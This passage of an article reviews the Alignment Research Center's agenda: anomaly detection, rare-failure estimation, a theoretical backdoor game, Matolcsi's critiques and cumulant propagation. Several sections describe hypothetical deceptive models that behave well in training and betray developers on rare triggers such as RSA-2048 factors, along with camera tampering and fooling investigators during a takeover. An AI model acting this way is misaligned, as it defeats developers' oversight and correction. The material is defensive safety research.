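4. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for a new plan, look for a part of π that explains at least 1 − ε of the training behaviour but does not explain the new prediction.
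5. Reject the plan if such a part exists.

The developer must look for partial explanations because nobody knows which parts of π describe tampering. In the simplest case, N separate mechanisms can each make the diamond appear safe, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. Christiano calls a set of mechanisms "plausibly good" if their probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

Suppose that in 90% of the training cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 9.99% the locks hold, and in 0.01% someone tampers with the camera. Let ε be 0.1%. The first two mechanisms together explain 99.99% of the cases, so they form a plausibly good set that excludes tampering. A new plan that relies on tampering falls outside this set, and the developer rejects it. A set that left out the locks would explain only 90.01% of the cases, so every plausibly good set includes them, and a plan that relies on the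 locks passes.

The method works only if there are limits on how one may divide up the explanation. Someone who could pick out individual cases could always cover 99.9% of the training data and miss the new input. The method can also raise false alarms. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, the method can leave out any one of them, so it would flag an ordinary plan.

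Christiano was more worried about new defences. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault during training, and the AI later stops a thief with a clever trick. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in training, so the method may flag the trick just as it would flag a hacked camera.

Christiano's proposed remedy adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is there, its presence explains the camera image, the plate's reading, and why the two agree. The developer looks for a part of the explanation that accounts for each reading separately on the new input but not for their agreement. If the sensors have been tampered with, such a part exists, because it can include the effect of tampering on each sensor and omit the link that makes the tampered sensors agree. That link hardly matters in training. A clever defence passes the check because each reading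 can be explained only by the diamond being safe, and any explanation of the training data must already link a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors. Christiano thought this might work for simple explanations, but he postponed it until ARC had a better idea of what its explanations would look like.

The method might also detect deceptive alignment. In training, a deceptive model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it later acts against its developers, its answers change because that decision has changed. If the method detects the difference, the developers can shut the model down and retrain it on that case. This would not be enough if a brief shutdown could itself cause a disaster, or if nobody could judge the flagged case.

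Christiano also suggested experiments for other researchers. For example, a language model may predict that a character in a story will scream, either because she is frightened or because she is excited, and a good method should tell the two apart. He thought such anomaly detection tasks were better for experiments than latent knowledge, because existing models already provide hard cases of anomaly detection but not of latent knowledge.

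### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In low probability estimation, a developer has a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a test C that returns 1 if an output is unacceptable, and wants to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. As with ordinary testing, running the model on a feasible number of random inputs would nearly always give an estimate of 0, whether the true rate was one in a billion or one in a trillion.

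An explanation could help estimate how often a rare failure occurs by breaking it into more common conditions. Suppose a model fails only when three independent internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in 1,000. In 10,000 runs, each condition would occur about ten times, but the failure would almost certainly not occur. Multiplying the three frequencies gives a failure rate of one in a billion.

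A developer could then train the model to make this estimate smaller. To look for deceptive alignment, she could choose a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in use, including any it would treat as a signal to misbehave. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not satisfy it by accident.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the idea on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The models were given eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, jumbled English or Spanish words, and fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate the probability that a model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely continuation.

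For each model and kind of input, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true frequency of each output token. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could call the model only 65,536 times per token. If a token has a probability of one in a million, that many random samples have about a 6% chance of producing it at all. The "true" frequencies are also rough for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would turn up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

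Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token. They use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs the token only after a word that appears once in a million inputs. If the new distribution includes the word half the time, each success counts as two millionths, and the average is the correct one in a million.

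Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each position in the input separately, making each token more or less common there according to its average effect on the target's score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. It can therefore find targets that depend on a combination of tokens, such as one that appears only when the last two tokens are the same.

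The method inspired by heuristic explanations was Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). For each sample, it records the list of numbers the model computes just before the final scores and splits that list into two uncorrelated parts. One part lies along a direction chosen for its effect on the target, and the other contains everything else. QLD then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Sorting the parts makes it possible to count the successes without checking each combination. A simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

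Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7. Since some methods often returned 0, which has no valid score, they also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the other 255 tokens. A developer worried about a real catastrophe would not have the known probabilities needed to fit such a curve.

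| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | Searches for inputs, one position at a time | Beat QLD; better than MHIS on smaller models |
| MHIS | Searches for inputs, including combinations | Beat QLD; better than ITGIS on larger models |
| QLD | Presumes two uncorrelated parts are independent | Lost to both searches but beat the two below |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | Fits a bell curve | Barely better than a constant guess |
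| Best constant guess | Stands in for random sampling | Worst |

The researchers developed the methods on four kinds of input and tested the finished versions on four others, with similar results. Another scoring rule ranked the methods in the same order. QLD did better than random sampling but worse than searching for bad inputs.

ARC still had a reason to continue with methods like QLD, which could reduce failures in a new way because they don't need to find the inputs that cause them. Training against inputs found by search is essentially adversarial training, which developers already use. Search also can't work in some cases. For example, SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. But it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the bits as random, which gives 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

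The experiment is a weak test of ARC's larger idea, because QLD presumes independence only at the model's last step and relies on samples for everything before it. Even at that step the presumption can fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. For example, a standard normal number z is uncorrelated with z², although z determines z². Wu and Hilton acknowledged that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token, whereas real dangers would involve long outputs or actions in the world.

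### What ARC proved about backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. This gives anomaly detection a clear test, because the backdoor and the ordinary part of the model are separate mechanisms. ARC's main result on the subject is purely theoretical. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined a game between an attacker and a defender:

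1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

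The defender can see the whole function and the suspicious input. Without that input the task can be impossible, since researchers had already used cryptography to construct backdoors that nobody can detect by inspecting the model alone. The trigger also has to be random. If the attacker could choose it first, she could pick a function that already behaves oddly on that input and remove the oddity, and the defender would not know which version was the original.

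With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender can be almost certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. To win, the defender learns from the function's answers on a few random inputs, predicts its answer on the suspicious one, and repeats this many times. If most of the predictions differ from the actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. This works because the samples probably miss the few inputs the attacker changed, so the predictions reflect the original function.

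A defender with limited time can use the same strategy whenever a fast program can learn the class from examples. Such a defender can also succeed on some classes that no fast program can learn, at least in a standard theoretical setting where programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues constructed one such class from random-looking functions. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and defence is trivial.

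But under common cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker can scramble the original and the altered circuit so thoroughly that a fast defender does hardly better than guessing.

The most encouraging result for ARC concerns decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The defender can look for a backdoor just by counting the questions used to reach an answer. A random input has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of reaching any particular answer that lies 30 questions deep, so a tree with 1,000 possible answers goes that deep with a probability of at most about one in a million. A backdoor that changes very few inputs must involve a deep answer in either the original or the altered tree. The original tree is unlikely to go deep on a random trigger, so a deep answer suggests a backdoor. This check requires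 only one run of the tree, which takes much less computation than learning the tree would. It also uses the tree's structure in roughly the way ARC hoped to use the structure of a neural network.

None of these theorems shows that anomaly detection works on a trained neural network. The result about circuits rules out a fast method that works on every possible program, but gradient descent may not scramble networks the way a cryptographer would scramble a program. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a fast defence exists for shallow circuits, a more natural class than their random-looking functions.

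### Matolcsi's objections to explaining everything

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. ARC supported him in writing up his objections, which he published that spring. He said his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero. He still thought the work might produce a useful technique.

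His first objection is that good explanations might not exist or might be too hard to find. ARC hoped to search for an explanation while training the model, and in December 2022 it suggested that the explanation would ideally be no larger than the model. ARC staff had already found an exception in the Game of Life, whose rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some regularities in it depend on a particular arrangement of 250 cells, which takes longer to describe than the rules. ARC argued that such an arrangement matters only if the grid is big enough for it to appear by chance, so a search with the same computing power as the model should find it.

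ARC also argued that failure would reveal a deeper problem, because if no efficient method can tell a safe diamond from a hacked camera, even perfect labels could not train an honest reporter. This argument is a good reason to study the question, but it does not make success more likely.

Matolcsi found it plausible that every surprising mathematical fact has a simple explanation, but he had doubts. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that width, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Most mathematicians believe it, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple explanation for it. He also thought that a formal language for all such reasoning would be revolutionary in mathematics, and that ARC had not made much progress towards one.

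When resources are limited, a search for explanations also needs a way to choose what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't learned a theory that connects them. A better explanation would derive both facts from gravity. If the search rewards this, it might use all its resources rediscovering physics that the model hasn't learned, and never reach the part of the model responsible for deception.

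Christiano replied in 2026, after he had returned to ARC, that the team no longer needed to divide up a budget in this way. It now wanted one explanation of everything the model had learned, roughly as large as the model. The explanation would leave out unimportant details, which an estimator would work out when it had more computing time. He conceded that this made the agenda look much more ambitious. The new plan removes the need to choose what to explain, but it requires explaining everything the model has learned, which makes Matolcsi's first objection more important.

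### Regularities that come only from data

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model learns from data and that nothing inside the model can explain. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full explanation involves an American election, but within the model this is just a fact about the training text. An explanation of the model has to take some such facts as given. But an explanation that also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to will be useless against deception.

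He saw the same difficulty with tools and people. If a model solves problems by running code or searching the web, explaining its success requires facts about software and the internet. Some explanations also depend on what others are trying to do. Most of us expect food in the shops because the staff are competent and it's their job to stock the shelves. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras.

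One reader suggested that a search for explanations could solve this problem the way gradient descent already does when it trains a model. Nobody has to specify that the model should memorise a president's name but derive other facts from general rules. The counter-argument was that gradient descent only has to find a model that performs well, while the search also has to uncover scheming, even if that doesn't improve the model's performance, without wasting effort on irrelevant details.

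ARC's position changed over the following year. In 2025, a member of its staff replied that the best case for the agenda was an intermediate goal, a theory of heuristic explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would probably require dealing with facts learned from data. After discussing it with others, the staff member agreed that no realistic use of the theory could avoid this problem and that ARC should, to some extent, work on it in parallel.

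Christiano's later reply is clearer about which facts can go unexplained. In 2025 the team had imagined taking some logical facts as given, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, so an explanation of a chess program should predict how much less often the program wins after losing its queen. Only facts about data from an unknown source may go unexplained, and the method should prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so the method should look for simpler facts that account for the behaviour.

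In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer gave another reason for treating the data differently. Gradient descent has shaped a model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world that way, apart from deliberate poisoning of the data. Developers can therefore use samples to estimate how often people ask for homework help, as long as they don't use samples to judge the model itself. Winer said ARC had spent very little time on this problem but could now state it as a series of definite technical questions.

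These replies give the distinction Matolcsi demanded between what needs explaining and what doesn't. They do not yet show that anyone can apply it to a real model, where knowledge of the world may be hard to separate from the mechanisms that use it. Christiano thought ARC could test this fairly quickly once it could explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it.

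### Matolcsi's objections to the two uses

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), his second post, Matolcsi begins with an easier version of the problem. Developers have a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one, and an anomaly is a case where the two would disagree. The hope was to match parts of the fast model to parts of the slow one. He doubts that such matches exist. A chess program that checks every possible continuation and a neural network that evaluates a position without searching ahead may choose the same move through entirely different steps.

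In the general version, Matolcsi expected frequent false alarms. Suppose a thief attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI stops them with its own swarm, although neither swarm appeared in training. It's hard to see why the diamond would count as safe for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspected that even an unfamiliar drill might set off the alarm, while his colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger cases. Nobody could settle the disagreement without a working algorithm.

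By then ARC had another idea for telling tampering from honest defence. If someone hacks only one of two cameras, the pictures contradict each other, whereas half of an honest defence may fail but won't usually produce a contradiction. A developer could therefore remove parts of a plan and see whether the predicted pictures still agree. Matolcsi liked the idea but saw several problems with it:

- The number of possible parts grows exponentially with the length of the plan, though a clever search might get around this.
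- An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of the instructions to them might not produce half-finished tampering.
- If a thief attacks the cameras, half of an honest defence would protect only some of them, so the pictures would contradict each other anyway.

He also questioned whether a deceptive model's betrayal would look unusual. If the model always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run, it behaves well in training and betrays its developers later for the same reason. Christiano answered in 2022 that the model's decision to be honest changes, even if its goal doesn't. The right description depends on how finely the explanation divides up the model's reasoning, and ARC had no rule for how finely to divide it.

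His third post, *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), raises a problem with multiplying frequencies. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about 8 times in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on what people type, and it may not be possible to infer that from the model's weights.

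ARC answered that an estimate only had to be as good as what the model "knows". Matolcsi said he still could not explain what this meant after more than a year of trying. If it meant extracting the model's own expectation of when its signal to attack will come, ARC would again face the original latent-knowledge problem.

Some triggers would also be too rare to matter in training. RSA-2048 is a very large number that nobody has factored. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the correct factors, which would prove that the input comes from a later time. Any distribution that developers construct today would give those factors an almost negligible probability, so training to lower the estimated risk would probably leave this behavior unchanged. The ARC staff member who replied in 2025 counted this among the objections that worried them most, along with false alarms and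 facts learned from data.

Matolcsi's posts also show a drawback of having few people who understand a plan. Soon after joining ARC, he volunteered to write public accounts of its agenda, but he could never describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood it best. He kept putting the work off, and blames himself for much of ARC's silence at the time. The delay in publishing his criticism is therefore not evidence that ARC tried to suppress it. But if someone who had discussed the plan with its inventors for over a year could not restate it to their satisfaction, outsiders had little chance of checking it.

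### How the expectations of 2022 turned out

The six months that ARC had allowed in December 2022 ended in June 2023, during the long gap between its significant publications. The team's work that year on defining explanations led to the paper on iterated expectations, but the paper's formal criterion did not work out. According to Matolcsi, by early 2025 ARC had set aside the search for a general formal language to concentrate on neural networks.

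The check for unusual reasons, called anomaly detection, has gone less well. ARC considered it one of the easier steps in 2022, but Winer wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He could not say how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues were still optimistic. He described the work as mostly on hold and listed it as an optional part of ARC's plan.

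The team's small size may have contributed. In late 2022 ARC divided its research roughly equally between defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them. It probably had three permanent researchers, so each area got about one person's time. Christiano and Xu had developed anomaly detection together, and by the time Winer wrote, Christiano was away and Xu had probably left. But the difficulty of the problem may be the main cause. A larger team would also have struggled to test a method that nobody could define, and it made sense for a small team to work first on the explanations the method needed.

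Low probability estimation has lasted better. The team could compare its estimates with correct answers, which showed that QLD did worse than a search for bad inputs. Winer's plan still includes estimating the chance of a catastrophe and training a model to reduce that chance.

The original question about latent knowledge is still open. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts it last in the order of work. ARC is first trying to explain pure computations, and then wants to move on to things people can observe. At that second stage, a good estimator could, for example, give the probability that an investigation would find something had gone badly wrong. This probability should rise sharply if a model began an attempt to take over, unless the model could also fool the investigators. To cover that case, ARC would have to refer to the hidden cause of the evidence, such as the diamond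 itself rather than its picture on the cameras. Christiano has some ideas about why this should be possible, but he says they are "far from a complete story".

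## Changing the goal to beating random sampling

Until 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to produce good estimates by reasoning from a network's structure, but it had no way to say when an estimate was good enough. That year it adopted a checkable standard, which was that an explanation should let a program estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. Eric Neyman, who is listed first on ARC's *Competing with sampling*, wrote that November that the team was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since his first internship there in 2022, and he gave the new goal most of the credit.

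### Why ARC chose sampling

The new goal comes from a simple plan for training safer models. A developer builds a detector, perhaps out of several AI systems working together, that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. A program searches for an input distribution on which the model causes as many catastrophes as possible, while the developer trains the model to cause as few as possible.

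This plan has two main weaknesses. A clever enough model might fool the detector, which ARC hopes to prevent with mechanistic anomaly detection. The plan also lacks an efficient way to estimate how often rare catastrophes happen, and the 2025 goal is meant to provide one.

In ARC's example, a detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, so multiplying their frequencies, as in low probability estimation, gives a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸. A developer would need about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one catastrophe, but only about 300 million to see each condition hold a hundred times. The structure of a real network would be much harder to describe.

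ARC expects an algorithm, not a person, to read its explanations and use them to make the estimate. It imagines an explanation as a text in a formal language, which might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. Most other research on the insides of networks aims for explanations that people can follow, even if they cover only part of the network.

### The matching sampling principle

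ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network design, θ its weights, x a random input, and E[M_θ(x)] the average output. A developer can estimate this average by running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of the output. For example, if ε is 1/100, this takes 10,000 runs, and the typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation.

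In ARC's first version of the principle, every network design has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the number of weights. For every ε, the estimator then has to meet three requirements:

- It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
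- It is mechanistic, which means that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In his 2026 overview for ARC, Winer illustrates the idea with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If a program checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 600 score +1 and 400 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator that treats the scores as unrelated starts from 0 and changes its estimate only for the numbers it has checked, which gives 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. It may pick those 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it doesn't use them to estimate the scores of the others.

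ARC argues that such a cautious estimator need not lose to sampling, because if the average really were 0.2, there would be a reason, and the explanation should include it. Its example is a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that sampling can detect after about 10,000 runs. Perhaps several gates share the same inputs, and the explanation can include this so that the estimator can correct for it. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to list those ten inputs, and the estimator checks all the combinations.

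If the estimator has time for only 512 combinations, it treats the rest as coin flips. Its expected squared error is about 1/8,000, compared with about 1/2,000 for 512 random samples. Because the gain can be this modest, ARC conjectures only that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling in every case. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to use.

### Closing a loophole, and finding the explanation

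The first version is flawed because the explanation could just state the average output and the estimator could copy it. This would take almost no time and have no error, but it wouldn't explain anything.

ARC's solution is to give the network a second input, which it calls the context, c. The explanation has to be complete before anyone picks c at random, and the estimator must then find the average output over x for that particular c. The error requirement becomes

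E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, each with its own average. An explanation about as long as the network is too short to list all these averages, so it has to describe something that holds across contexts. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over c, because a context could itself be a complicated program. To be accurate for every c, an estimator would have to estimate the behavior of any such program without an explanation of it.

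Under the corrected principle, a good explanation exists, but it is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has another version, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T uses a list of random choices, s, to produce the weights T(s). An explaining algorithm receives the same list, so it can follow the same training run and build an explanation as the network learns. The explaining algorithm may take at most a fixed multiple of the training time, and the error is now averaged over s as well as c.

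If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total cost doubles. ARC considers this a small expense if it avoids a catastrophe. The limit was stricter in the 2021 report, where ARC wanted a safe model to cost about the same to train as an unsafe one.

The estimator does not have to check that the explanation is true. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. There may be no short proof that the average is so high, but an explaining algorithm that followed the search can report the average, and the estimator has to accept it without proof.

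### From random directions to random networks

ARC started with problems that involve no training. The first was to estimate, given some random vectors in a high-dimensional space, what share of all directions lies within 90 degrees of all the vectors. For k vectors at right angles to each other, the answer is 1/2ᵏ. Random vectors are only roughly at right angles, so the estimator has to correct for this. ARC's algorithm adds one vector at a time and keeps a simple polynomial that approximates the result so far. ARC adapted this method to estimate how often a random logical formula is true, and to estimate the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s.

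ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general method, which alternates between two kinds of step. A "deduction" step carries out one part of the calculation exactly. A "projection" step then simplifies the result, which would otherwise grow exponentially. Cumulant propagation, ARC's method for neural networks, works the same way.

Cumulants are numbers that describe how quantities vary, separately and together. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the average of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y, or the variance if they are the same quantity. Higher cumulants are whatever remains after subtracting the contributions of lower ones. For three quantities,

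E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

If X, Y and Z are jointly normal, all their cumulants of third and higher order are 0, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve.

They can correct the kind of error covariance propagation makes. In the earlier example of a neuron that adds ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), covariance propagation gave an estimate 8% too low. The sum's distribution is lopsided, with a third-order cumulant of 0.218. Including this cumulant raises the estimate from 0.153 to 0.165, which is less than 1% too low.

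For a whole network, the method starts from the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, each has a variance of 1 and all the other cumulants are 0. Multiplying by a weight matrix is exact, as in covariance propagation. At the ReLU step, the method replaces ReLU with a polynomial that fits it well when the neuron's input follows a bell curve with the estimated average and variance, then calculates the resulting cumulants. It reads off the averages at the last layer without ever running the network on an input.

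The main setting is K, the highest order of cumulant to track. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 entries in its covariance table, about 17 million in its third-order table and about 4.3 billion in its fourth-order table, although many are duplicates.

### What made the 2022 method competitive

ARC had published cumulant propagation in 2022, but in its original form the method does not keep up with sampling on wide networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, worked out why and corrected it. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked on rare outputs in 2024.)

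In a wide network with random weights, the covariance of two different neurons is usually around 1/√n, where n is the width. At width 256 this is about 0.06, so the terms the method leaves out are very small. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Leaving out terms in which a neuron is repeated therefore causes an error that widening the network does not remove.

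The researchers therefore calculate cumulants with repeated neurons separately and more precisely. When K is odd, they also track one more number, which for K = 1 is the total variance of the layer. With these changes, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. In a test without them, the error no longer fell as width increased, and sampling did better.

They also found a compressed way to store the tables when K is 3 or more, which gives the same estimates but cuts computing time by a factor of about n.

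### How much cheaper it is

One run of a network with a fixed number of layers takes time proportional to n², because each layer multiplies by an n-by-n matrix. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs, so it takes time of order n²/ε² in total. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time of order n/ε². Wu and colleagues prove this for polynomial activation functions and for ε no larger than about 1/n. They expect the proof to extend to functions such as ReLU, which they used in most of their experiments.

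For example, in a network with 4 hidden layers and width 256, sampling with ε = 1/256 needs 256², or 65,536, runs. Each run uses five weight matrices with 65,536 entries each and so takes 327,680 multiply-adds, for a total of about 2.1 × 10¹⁰. In theory, the new method could need as little as 1/256 of that compute, but this estimate ignores constant factors, which can be large, so only an experiment can show the actual saving.

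The researchers tested random networks with widths from 4 to 256 and with 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling. With 4 hidden layers they did around 10 to 100 times better, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. The method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sample inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of 10.

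The advantage was greater for rare events, which matter more for safety. In this test, the last layer output 1 if a number was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing 0 once the probability drops below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million. It remained the best method tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller, after which no method did much better than guessing 0.

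These results look better than QLD's in 2024, but the two tests are hard to compare. The 2026 test used random networks instead of trained language models and did not include a search for bad inputs, the kind of method that beat QLD.

Since the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can also train a network on them directly. The researchers trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random one of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that random errors tend to cancel out over many training steps, while a mechanistic estimate may be wrong in the same direction each time.

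### Depth, running time and training

The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their experimental results roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 8 when K is 3, while sampling's error would stay the same. With 8 hidden layers at width 256, the version with K = 4 did worse than sampling. A wider network would reverse this, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep networks or for narrow ones. ARC has since invited outsiders to improve on its estimates through a prize contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge.

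The savings are also measured in operations, not time. On current graphics processors, the method was faster than sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that it is often slower overall. A small share of the operations, which run in slow Python code, takes up most of the time. The operation counts also leave out duplicate calculations that the current code does but a better program would skip. The slowness is probably just an engineering problem, but for now the method would not save time on most of these networks.

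The most serious limit is that the paper covers only networks with random weights, which do nothing useful or dangerous. In a trained network, a few particular high-order cumulants may matter more than all the low-order ones, and the method cannot identify them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which the base case is networks at the start of training, some of which the paper covers. The next step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each step of gradient descent, so that it always specifies which cumulants to follow. ARC expects this to be much more difficult.

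ARC had started work in 2025 on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output layer's weights. The explanation stores tables that summarise what the network has learned, and the estimator must sum an infinite series of terms built from them. In November 2025 ARC could compute this sum only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. The paper on random networks, released in May 2026, still listed trained networks as an open problem.

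### Tiny trained networks that ARC can't explain

The difficulty does not come from size. ARC can estimate the average output of the random network with 4 hidden layers very well, even though it has 327,680 weights. The trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, which came out in January 2026, have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and ARC can fully explain only the smallest of them.

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second-largest. For ARC, explaining one of these networks means estimating mechanistically how often it is right. ARC judges an estimate by comparing its error with that of random sampling, or by surprise accounting. Under surprise accounting, an explanation is complete when its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into training the network.

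| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network's output has six flat pieces that meet at the origin, and ARC could check them one by one. In four of the pieces, the network is always right. In the other two, it compares the numbers with weights that are equal to within about 1 part in 2,000, so it makes a mistake only when the numbers are almost identical. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. ARC puts the total surprise at about 40 bits.

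The same approach worked for the network with 32 weights once ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of pieces. The estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the approach is hopeless for the network with 432 weights.

There, ARC looked for groups of neurons with a clear function. One neuron holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raises the maximum. After 3, 1 and 5, for example, the first holds 3 and the second holds 2. Three more neurons track similar quantities, such as the maximum with one specific position left out. These help find the second-largest number, which is the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the time.

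This gives a lot of insight into 5 of the 16 neurons, but most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. ARC could not use this knowledge to produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy, and it says that doing so for most of the larger networks would be a major research breakthrough. It published the 432-weight network as an open challenge.

There has been little confirmed progress since then. In the comments on *Returning to ARC* in August 2026, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone". One commenter replied that he had already done it, with a tool that calculates the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights. According to a summary that an AI model wrote for him, the result was 0.953019 and matched random sampling exactly. The code is private, so others can't check it. The exact match is also a reason for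 doubt, since random sampling nearly always gives a slightly different figure. If both numbers came from the same samples, the tool may have described the network's mistakes without predicting how often they happen.

### What a measurable goal did for a small team

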